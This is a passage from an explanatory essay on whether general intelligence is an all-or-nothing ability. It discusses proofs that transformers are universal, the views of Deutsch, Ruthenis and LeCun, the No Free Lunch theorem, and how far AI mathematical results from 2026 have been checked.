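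A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), points out that the software around Flan-U-PaLM had done part of the computation, and proves a similar result for a model without such help. In a later scheme by Lewandowski and colleagues, a model reads two symbols in a long string, adds one or two symbols to the end and moves along by one. A set of 1,857 rules of this kind is enough for universal computation, and they found a prompt that made a version of Meta's Llama 4 follow every rule correctly. They then obtained the same result from networks with random, untrained weights by training a separate codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for which the random network gives the correct outputs.

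These networks were universal before any training. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's "programmability", or how easily someone can find a prompt that makes the model do what they want, rather than giving the model its computational power. Unlike universality, programmability comes in degrees, and it explains much more of the difference between a useful model and a useless one.

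They also argue that when a language model fails at a task, the cause is not a limit on what it can compute, because some prompt would have produced the right answer. This may be true, but if a person has to work out the method and explain it in the prompt, most of the credit belongs to that person, as it does to the makers of a traditional chess program.

#### From possible models to real ones

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no fixed transformer with limited precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. They also show that an agent, which calls a transformer repeatedly and stores the results in memory, can in theory carry out any computation. They gave three language models 1,300 expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Each model either answered in one go or worked as an agent, doing one operation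 at a time. On the longest expressions, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate.

The design clearly helped, but it didn't make the models reliable. The agent based on GLM4.5-air still got about 17 per cent of all the expressions wrong. It did the operations in the wrong order in 60 cases and made an arithmetic mistake in 66. The proof shows that someone could construct a transformer that makes no such mistakes, not that ordinary training will produce one. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma therefore want such proofs to show that a network can learn the computation from data as well as represent it. Cui and colleagues likewise say that Turing-completeness doesn't show whether a model can acquire a solution, generalize it or use it robustly.

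A system can also be proved universal even if it needs too many steps to be practical. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, by Li and Wang, reports that earlier constructions for transformers of fixed size had this problem. If a Turing machine used a million squares of tape, the transformer had to write at least on the order of a million tokens to imitate a single step. Li and Wang greatly reduce this number, but their result still concerns what a suitably built transformer could do.

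A blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT draws a stronger conclusion, that the transformer "isn't just a pattern matcher" but a fully capable, programmable computer. However, a programmable computer can run a program that only matches patterns. The proofs refute the claim that the design of transformers rules out general computation, but they leave open what a trained model has learned to compute, which is the main thing people want to know when they ask whether it is intelligent.

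### How much the argument supports

The argument from universal computation shows that very simple parts can produce an all-or-nothing ability with unlimited reach, so the idea of such an ability is not absurd. It also suggests that if we can never understand some subject, the reason is not that our brains perform the wrong kind of computation.

But universality doesn't draw the distinctions that either side of the debate wants. It puts humans in the same class as laptops and untrained networks, and it may exclude a version of Astra that can learn new games. Defenders can answer that universality is only one requirement for general intelligence, but an ability can come in degrees even if one of its requirements doesn't. For example, playing the violin requires having a violin, which is all-or-nothing, but some people play much better than others.

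Defenders of the all-or-nothing view therefore need to identify something else that people have and laptops lack, and show that no system could have only part of it. The most obvious candidate, the ability to find the right program, seems to come in degrees. Ruthenis proposes a general ability to plan, and Deutsch proposes the ability to create explanations.

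## Explaining and planning as all-or-nothing abilities

Ruthenis and Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, each propose an ability and argue in detail that no system could have only part of it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

For Deutsch, to explain something is to describe what is really there and how it produces what we see. Farmers have always known that winter follows autumn. The explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and from this we can work out that Australia has summer in December and that Mars, whose axis is also tilted, has seasons too. Deutsch calls this range of application an explanation's reach. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, beings that can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. The argument can be set out in five steps:

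1. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting them from data.
2. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, so nothing explicable is of a kind that computation cannot represent.
3. If people could not understand something explicable, the obstacle would therefore have to be a lack of speed or memory, and they can add to both with paper and computers.
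4. So a system that can create explanations can reach everything explicable, while any other system stays within bounds fixed by its genes or its programmers.
5. An AGI would have this same ability, so it would be a person, and could differ from us in knowledge and speed but not in reach.

Deutsch takes the first step from the philosopher Karl Popper. No number of measurements of falling apples contains the idea that space-time is curved, so somebody had to guess it, and others then looked for mistakes. This describes scientific theories well but other learning less well, since a child picks up her town's accent without seeming to criticise any guesses about it.

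The fourth step matters most for the all-or-nothing question. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for. He concludes that apes have no general intelligence, rather than a little. His book also compares the ability to explain with numeral systems. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. A small improvement can therefore remove a system's limits, and Deutsch calls this a jump to universality. The comparison shows that such jumps happen, but it doesn't show that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing in this way.

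Because Deutsch defines people by this ability, the fifth step has moral consequences. In the essay, he says that taking away the computer an AGI is running on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment, and he asks whether a thousand identical copies would get one vote or a thousand. He also allows for enormous differences among people, since an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most. But he thinks better chatbots do not bring us nearer to AGI. A summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, his talk with Clifford Siskin, lists the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that, as a computer program, AI is "the opposite of AGI". His essay suggests this is because engineers usually want a program that cannot break the constraints they set, whereas a creative being can question any constraint.

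#### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer, and Deutsch had joined the conversation by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman imagined that in a few years a model called GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity" and could tell its story, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have been trying to do for about a century. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, provided the model could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had reached the solution.

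The condition about the story is the important part of Deutsch's answer. He holds, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A program ordered to try equations until one worked might find the right theory and still not qualify as AGI. The story would also have to be true. A language model trained on hundreds of scientists' memoirs can write a convincing account of its own curiosity, so an investigator would need records of what the model did.

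Success at quantum gravity would persuade Deutsch that a machine has the ability, but he doesn't require it, because no person has succeeded either. He doesn't say in the exchange what would persuade him that the ability comes in degrees.

### Ruthenis's general planner

Ruthenis argues that when a subject becomes too complicated to follow in detail, people group its parts into larger objects and think about those instead. Chess players think in strategies rather than single moves, and economists treat thousands of traders as one market. The larger objects follow their own rules. A ball doesn't behave like the particles it consists of, and someone who knows a language's grammar may have no idea how to construct a plot. Since people can handle each new set of rules, Ruthenis concludes that they can model anything that has a mathematical description, limited only by memory and speed.

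He thinks a mind needs two things to be capable in every domain. One is a way to build a model of any new domain, which requires Turing-completeness. The other is a planning algorithm that can work out what to do from any such model and a goal. He calls only the planning algorithm "general intelligence".

An animal that bites into an unfamiliar fruit learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same moment, because it finds the taste pleasant or unpleasant. But a person can listen to the rules of a new board game and work out some tactics before anyone has made a move. She first builds a model of the game and then plans with it. A mind that could only build models might form an accurate picture of the game but couldn't use it, because its habits of action had developed for other purposes. If it could plan but not build models, it would have nothing new to plan with. Ruthenis therefore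 treats model-building as a prerequisite of planning, and says that general planning is all-or-nothing because Turing-completeness is.

This inference is weak for the same reason as with the violin, but Ruthenis has two further arguments. He points out that a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty must follow them. Similarly, perhaps only one design for a general planner is possible. Even then, a system might follow that design only roughly, as most people follow the rules of probability.

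His other argument is that any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to summarise that world, and it can't know in advance what sort of summary it will need next. He concludes that it must be able to model anything to function. But foxes function well without modelling chemistry or politics. The argument shows at most that an agent would need this ability if it had to operate in every domain.

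#### The mechanism and its effects

Ruthenis separates the moment when the planning mechanism comes together from the later moment when its effects become visible, so a system could acquire general intelligence without immediately becoming formidable. At first the mechanism might have little computing power, and older habits might override it most of the time. The rest of the mind would not yet have learned when to use it. He notes that humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. He guesses that an AI's planning mechanism would be powerful almost from the start, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

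In a footnote, Ruthenis imagines a general intelligence that can rewrite any of its mental routines, monitored by a second one that deletes any routine for writing perfect computer code. He accepts that the combined system is less general than the first intelligence alone, but attributes this to the arrangement, not the algorithm. On this view, a whole mind can be more or less general, but the mechanism inside it is either present or absent. People who think general intelligence is graded are usually describing whole minds, so part of their disagreement with Ruthenis is about what "general intelligence" refers to.

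### Could there be a limited explainer?

Deutsch's fourth step rules out a mind that can create real explanations, but only up to a fixed limit. Such a mind doesn't seem hard to imagine. Suppose a creature can guess at explanations and criticise them, but only for objects that push and pull on one another. It could discover for itself how clocks and pumps work, but it could not explain money, grammar or probability.

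Simulating a market on a computer made of rods and gears would not help her understand it, just as calculating the behaviour of electrons by hand does not help a child understand them. But Deutsch could reply that she can also criticise her own way of thinking. If her explanations of the market kept failing, she might guess that the world contains something besides pushes and pulls. This could free her from some limits, but it shows that she would escape all of them only if we assume that a mind can always form the guess it needs, which is what Deutsch has to prove.

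People may have limits of this kind too. Kant thought that the mind imposes categories on everything it perceives, and Noam Chomsky argues that we are born with some of the structure of language. We can't erase any such built-in structure and start again. Ruthenis answers that nobody has yet found anything that people cannot model. This is some evidence for his view, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a subject that people could never understand might look like an ordinary unsolved problem.

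### The word "any"

Both theories define the ability as one that works on *anything*, so by definition a mind either has it or lacks it. But a mind that just misses the definition could still be nearly as capable, just as a key that opens every door in a building except the broom cupboard is nearly as useful as the master key. Deutsch and Ruthenis need to show that minds just short of universality would be far weaker than universal ones. Ruthenis says they would be and hopes to establish this mathematically, but he has offered no proof.

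One critic raised a related difficulty, which is that a planner able to use any model already exists in theory. AIXI, an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI seems to meet both of Ruthenis's requirements, but no computer can run it, and versions simplified enough to run have played only small games.

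Ruthenis replied that using one's own abstractions for planning is difficult and needs a specific algorithm. Elsewhere he requires a general intelligence to find new methods "efficiently", which explains why AIXI has so little practical use. Without this requirement, a search that would outlast the universe would count as general intelligence. But efficiency comes in degrees, so Ruthenis has to explain why one planner could not be half as efficient as another, or efficient in most domains but not all.

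### Continuous growth beneath a threshold

In a written exchange with Ruthenis, another critic agreed that universality is binary but rejected most of the conclusions Ruthenis drew from it. He expected a system's learned methods to become more complex and general fairly continuously, and the system to become universal when they passed some threshold, with no jump in ability at that point. He thought it plausible that the language models of the time had already passed this threshold.

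Ruthenis answered that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Before becoming universal, a system can improve its methods only with outside help, for example from trial and error. Afterwards, it can keep using new concepts to form others without waiting for feedback from the world. The critic accepted that this could start a new feedback loop, but he saw no reason to expect it to be much more powerful than existing ones, such as AI tools helping researchers to build better AI tools.

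Ruthenis thought a universal system would improve quickly, because existing data may already contain enough information to settle many open scientific questions, and thinking is faster than experimenting. He pointed to programs that predict protein shapes better than any method people had worked out by hand. These programs show that the data held more information than people had found in it, but they are narrow systems trained on a large collection of experimental results, so they are poor evidence that extracting such information requires general intelligence. The exchange also moved from whether universality is a difference in kind to how fast a universal system would improve, which is a separate question.

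#### A series that grows and then diverges

A third critic found it strange to say that GPT-4 had no general intelligence whatever, and suggested a comparison that gives something to both sides. Take the sum

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + *ar*³ + …

which equals *a*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is at least 0 and less than 1. As *r* rises in equal steps, the sum rises faster and faster:

| *r* | Sum |
|---|---|
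| 0.5 | 2*a* |
| 0.6 | 2.5*a* |
| 0.7 | 3.3*a* |
| 0.8 | 5*a* |
| 0.9 | 10*a* |
| 1 | no limit |

We could read *r* as the average number of further useful ideas that each idea leads to. If *r* is below 1, a line of thought eventually runs out, though it may go a long way first. Once *r* reaches 1, the expected total number of ideas has no limit. This is a difference in kind, but *r* itself changes smoothly, and increases in it have large effects well before it reaches 1.

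The comparison fits Ruthenis's caveat because the difference is hard to see early on. After ten terms, the sum is 10*a* if *r* is 1 and about 9.56*a* if *r* is 0.99. After a thousand terms, the sums are 1,000*a* and almost exactly 100*a*. But the comparison does not fit his claim that a system slightly below the threshold is dramatically more limited, because the two are practically equal on any task that needs only ten steps. Nobody has shown that minds behave like this series, but it does prove that an all-or-nothing property is compatible with continuous growth, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

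### What could refute the view?

If a weak general intelligence looks the same from the outside as a system with none, then failing a test can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Passing is inconclusive too, because the system may only be filling in templates from its training. Ruthenis admits that general intelligence is very hard to verify from the outside at any level of ability between producing gibberish and taking over the world.

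When pressed, he suggested some tests. One was to explain a new board game about as complex as chess to a model in words, and see whether the model played as well as an average beginner. He said his view would be false if a system could do such things and its abilities did not then grow explosively. He immediately added that the game might be too similar to others in the model's training. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to what he described, but those games are simpler than chess, and they too may be too similar to games in the model's training.

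He also considered training a model only on what people knew up to some date and testing whether it could reproduce later discoveries. If the gap between the cutoff and the discovery were short, the model might succeed just by combining distant ideas. For example, it could connect biology and physics directly because it was trained on both literatures, whereas no human biologist knows all of physics. If the gap were eighty years, most people would fail too. A suitable gap may lie somewhere in between, but he did not know how to find it.

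Ruthenis would have more trust in tools that let researchers look inside a model for the planning mechanism itself. His claim is therefore testable in principle, but only once somebody can describe precisely what to look for. He also said he would change his mind if AI systems' abilities improved gradually until they were inventing new scientific fields. He would consider an AI generally intelligent if it could invent such a field without human steering, as a means to some other end.

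Another participant in these debates proposed a more modest criterion. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking new concepts directly from AI systems and using them in further theory, but he would learn much less from an AI system proving something previously unproved.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems produced new mathematics on a large scale in 2026, so mathematics is the best place to compare these criteria with events. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved an old conjecture that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* describes arrangements with at least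 *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014.

*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model got six or seven out of ten research questions basically right. Later that summer OpenAI published ten proofs and said each had cost less than $2,000, though Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many attempts had failed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the published results came from one agent answering one prompt.

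#### How much outsiders have checked

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's collection have such a version. The same paper explains that a Lean check can be sound and still fail to establish the announced claim, because someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches that claim.

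This problem arose with the year's most famous result. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of a lemma for which the code proves a weaker statement than the paper does. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the Lean check doesn't certify the human-readable proof.

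OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, who examined the Yang–Mills result more closely. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and has a property called a mass gap. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first too weak to establish this claim. The submission passed the stronger tests they devised, but it did not properly credit earlier work.

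Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, doesn't think the result settles even the first part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official problem description, which excludes existence proofs of this type unless they also establish certain properties of the theory. He and the committee therefore disagree more about whether the theorem meets the prize's requirements than about whether it is true.

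Other results had received less scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. As of 7 November, experts had not yet given a verdict on their proofs, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). On 23 November, the two companies published separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which says that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no documented review by human mathematicians.

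#### Deutsch's criterion

Even if these proofs are all correct, the results don't meet the condition that Deutsch gave Altman, because people chose the problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) gives OpenAI's account that it began work on the fluid equations on 1 September because of a false rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The company chose this problem because it feared it had fallen behind. About ten thousand agents then found a proof in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to "mathematicians at OpenAI".

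The systems do somewhat better at explaining how they reached their results. Along with the ten proofs, OpenAI published a document in which a model reconstructed the work from its private reasoning. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so they cannot tell how accurate the reconstruction is.

Deutsch's condition about choosing the problem may be too strict as a test of ability. A doctoral student often works on whatever her supervisor suggests, and we don't doubt that she is a person. Deutsch could answer that she chose to study mathematics and makes many other choices in her life. But then the evidence of her general intelligence comes mostly from outside her thesis, and proving many more theorems would not be evidence for or against an AI system's general intelligence.

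The results bear more directly on conjecture and criticism. Finding a long proof involves trying ideas and discarding those that fail, so these systems appear to do something like both. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can do much of the criticism by checking each step. A theory of quantum gravity would also have to explain the world well, and no program can check that. A proof also doesn't always explain much. The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes its reviewers as writing that they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

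#### Ruthenis's criteria

Ruthenis would probably attribute the Yang–Mills proof to combining known ideas. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complex but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. After looking through the released material, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas.

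Two results from November are harder to dismiss in this way. Root.cz reports that several of the new computer science theorems rest on a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems. If mathematicians adopt the framework, it would meet the more modest criterion about new concepts, though it would still be some way from a new field.

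The other result is a theorem that OpenAI had not announced. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it as an intermediate step in a long preprint about multiplying matrices. If correct, it would settle a question open since the early 1970s by showing that any circuit that can detect a repeated item in a list needs a number of components that grows faster than the list's length. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says that specialists have yet to verify it. The model apparently produced the step as a means to another end, which is one part of Ruthenis's condition for inventing a field. But Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on OpenAI's team recognised its importance, and nothing in the report suggests that the model did.

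These results are harder to reconcile with another of Ruthenis's claims. In 2023 he wrote that an AI research assistant would either lack general intelligence, and so contribute nothing new, or have it, and so threaten human survival. The systems of 2026 have contributed new results, at least some of which have passed outside checks, and people can still decide what the systems work on. Ruthenis could say that these systems are general but weak, since his caveat allows for a short period of that sort. Or he could say that finding new theorems does not require general intelligence, in which case a system without it can be much more useful than he expected. Either answer allows for a wide range of systems between the two cases he described.

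The year's progress does not settle whether the underlying mechanism is all or nothing. Models went from scattered successes in the spring to hundreds of claimed results in October, but they worked on different problems with very different amounts of computing, so nobody can plot the results on a single curve. OpenAI produced the largest batch with an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot inspect for a general planner.

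## How general human intelligence is

People who think general intelligence is all or nothing usually give humans as their example. If humans are specialists, that example fails, and nobody can point to another. Yann LeCun thinks humans are specialists. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said that we think of ourselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the public quarrel that followed. He had long disliked the term AGI, and Columbia Engineering quotes him telling an audience at Columbia University, "I hate that term."

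### The No Free Lunch theorem

Both LeCun and Chollet appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which is a family of results. In the best-known version, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two methods of searching for a solution perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Similar theorems hold for methods of learning.

Suppose, for example, that we see two binary digits and have to predict the third. One method repeats the second digit, another predicts its opposite, and another always predicts 0.

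| Digits seen | Possible third digits | "Repeat" predicts | "Opposite" predicts | "Always 0" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible strings, two for each row. Whatever a method predicts in a row, it is right for one string and wrong for the other, so every method predicts four of the eight correctly. A longer run of digits would not help, because even after a million zeros, half of the possible continuations begin with a 1.

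Only the unseen digit counts towards the score. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorems leave out cases a learner has already met, because it could get those right from memory. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) applies the result to programs that sort things into classes. A general-purpose program does exactly as well as any other when averaged over all possible distributions of cases.

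The theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence, because its average gives every conceivable problem equal weight. Suppose in our world the third digit matches the second nine times out of ten. "Repeat" then scores 0.9 and "Opposite" scores 0.1. The theorem still holds, because it also counts a mirror-image world in which the scores are reversed. It would give us a reason to doubt "Repeat" only if we were just as likely to live in that world as in ours.

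Most of the problems in the no-free-lunch average have almost no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can come from a program more than ten digits shorter than the string, so nearly all long strings are close to random and no method could learn to predict them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if we give simpler problems more weight, some methods do better on average than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well.

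We can't prove that the world will stay regular. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says it is absurd in real life to assume that anything is equally likely to happen next, but it concedes David Hume's point that trusting regularities because they have held so far is circular. This doesn't support LeCun's position, since a specialist relies on regularities as much as a generalist does. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but not one that copes with a very wide range of problems in a world like ours.

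### Broad but specialized

Chollet accepts that the uniform average is unrealistic, but he draws from the theorem the more modest lesson that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about them. The assumptions people are born with therefore make them able to learn rather than restrict that ability. They also determine what people learn easily, so he expects human intelligence to be broad but specialized.

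Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested a crowd of people at sprinting, swimming and throwing, people who did well at one would tend to do well at the others, and factor analysis would give us a physical equivalent of *g*. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest and play basketball. Chollet finds this range remarkable and thinks evolution favoured adaptability in both body and mind. But even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe, and Chollet thinks human minds are similarly unsuited to most conceivable tasks.

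Chollet's best evidence comes from pairs of tasks that look alike but differ greatly in how well people do them. Given a small number of dots on a page, people can find close to the shortest route that visits every dot and returns to the start, and the time they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of dots. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited dot. People are also excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse at fitting solid ones, and practically helpless in four dimensions. Chollet suggests that people solve such puzzles with perceptual strategies that depend on brain systems for navigating in two dimensions. He adds that people are also bad at planning more than a few years ahead and at multiplying ten-digit numbers, which overloads working memory.

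These results show that human intuition is specialized, but they don't show that people can't learn the harder tasks. Anyone can learn the farthest-dot rule in a minute and then match its performance. Mathematicians can't picture four dimensions either, but they can describe a point with four numbers and calculate distances almost as they would in two dimensions. People can't get around their physical limits this way, so the comparison with fitness probably makes the mind look more limited than it is.

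Chollet can reply that a child finds her way around a room without lessons, while a student needs years of mathematics to work comfortably in four dimensions. By his measure, learning efficiency, people are much more intelligent at the first kind of task than the second. He concludes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a spectrum that depends partly on the range of tasks we consider. Someone who believes in a difference in kind would say that people can learn four-dimensional geometry, only slowly, and the experiments are consistent with both views.

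### Are people bad at chess?

LeCun's favourite example of human limits is chess. "We suck," he said on the podcast, because we lack the speed and memory to search through many sequences of moves. How difficult a task feels to us is also a poor guide to how difficult it is. LeCun cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

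But skill at a single game is weak evidence about generality. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still the more general athlete. Fast Company (2025) reports that many researchers make this objection.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it meets. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and current AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was more impressed that a species that evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

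Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being good at everything. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) explains the distinction more clearly. A universal system would be competent at all tasks, which is impossible for any limited being, whereas a general system becomes competent by learning and by applying what it has learned to new tasks. But Hassabis defines "general" as able to learn *anything* computable, which comes close to universality.

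It also asks for more than any computable learner can achieve. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some tasks at which other learners succeed, and this version of the result doesn't depend on averaging over all problems. Suppose a woman has to predict a series of binary digits, and the person setting the series has a perfect simulation of her. He runs the simulation to find out what she will predict, then makes the next digit the opposite. When she notices that she is always wrong and reverses her guesses, the simulation does the same, so she never gets a digit right. If she is computable, so is the series, and a rival who runs the simulation and reverses its answers would predict every digit.

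More time or memory wouldn't help her, because the simulation would have them too. Nobody is likely to meet such a series outside a thought experiment, so it has little bearing on how useful human intelligence is. But it does show that being able to *run* any program, as a Turing-complete system can, is different from being able to *learn* any computable pattern from examples, which no computer program can do.

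### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal with general intelligence, since they think humans have neither in his sense. They doubt that the brain is even roughly Turing-complete, but argue that even if it is, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

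The point about functions is true. A rule could give a yes or a no for every combination of forty yes-or-no facts. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a typical rule of this kind is so irregular that we could state it only by listing every answer, which would take about 35,000 years at one a second. But nobody wants to learn a rule like that, and with 400 facts, no computer that fits in the observable universe could store one. A standard for general intelligence that excluded people because of this limit would therefore exclude everything else too.

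Goldfeder and colleagues more or less accept that consequence. They argue that a definition of AGI that covers every computable task can't be met, while one limited to what humans do isn't really about generality. This complaint is fair if "general" means "without exception", but in ordinary English it often doesn't. A general hospital is still called general even though it sends some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, because engineers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them.

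They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Their definition resembles Chollet's, except that they drop the word "general" and object to using human performance as the benchmark.

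The proposal doesn't define usefulness, which determines which tasks outside the human range count. Goldfeder and colleagues leave that definition to others. Speed also depends on hardware, since a program that runs on twice as many chips may learn in half the time from the same examples. And speed alone doesn't measure how many kinds of task a system can learn. A system that masters any board game in a minute but can learn nothing else would score very well unless the test also covered other tasks.

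Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build specialists. They point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made its great advance in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that problem, and they doubt that the same AI should also fold laundry. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among ever more tasks, they argue, each task's share approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who learns arithmetic can use it in bookkeeping, carpentry and physics without relearning it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure, though they add that it can do harm when the tasks conflict. How much a system loses by taking on more tasks therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which researchers have to find out case by case.

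### People with tools and a culture

The most persuasive answer to this evidence of human limits is that people find ways around them. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, but on paper the task becomes a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition, none of which strains the memory. Telescopes turn radio waves that nobody can sense into pictures. Companies and universities divide work that is too large for one person. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* counts moving reasoning into proofs, symbols and tools as part of what makes human intelligence general.

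Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't do well. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than bats. People can also use sonar to map the ocean floor.

However, this reply is about a person with equipment rather than a person alone, and much of the ability comes from the equipment. In 2008 the psychologist Michael Frank and colleagues published a study of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. Counting words seem to be a tool for keeping track of exact amounts, and an English-speaking child learns them from her parents instead of having to invent them. No single person could have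 designed a 747, least of all someone starting from a life of hunting and gathering.

On the other hand, tools only help a creature that can use them. A dog can't learn geometry from a book. A person brings the ability to learn to use tools and, more rarely, to improve them or invent new ones, but what she can do with that ability depends on what earlier generations have left her. The notes that one AI model left for another on ARC-AGI-3 played a similar role.

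The generality of what people have achieved belongs mostly to people together with their tools and culture, and nobody requires it of an individual. Some academics who believe AGI has arrived rely on this point in their argument. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than AI models now provide. A person's own generality lies in what she could learn with the right tools and teaching, but this is harder to observe, and people differ in how much of it they show.

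The all-or-nothing view has to count external tools as part of human intelligence. Its defenders could say that people are distinctive because they can make tools that overcome their own limits, and that this ability has no ceiling. Chollet agrees that pooling people over time or giving them external resources makes them more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and doesn't make them universal. The same standard has to apply to machines, so anyone who counts paper and libraries as part of human intelligence can't object to an AI system because it relies on software to keep its notes.

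### What the two sides disagree about

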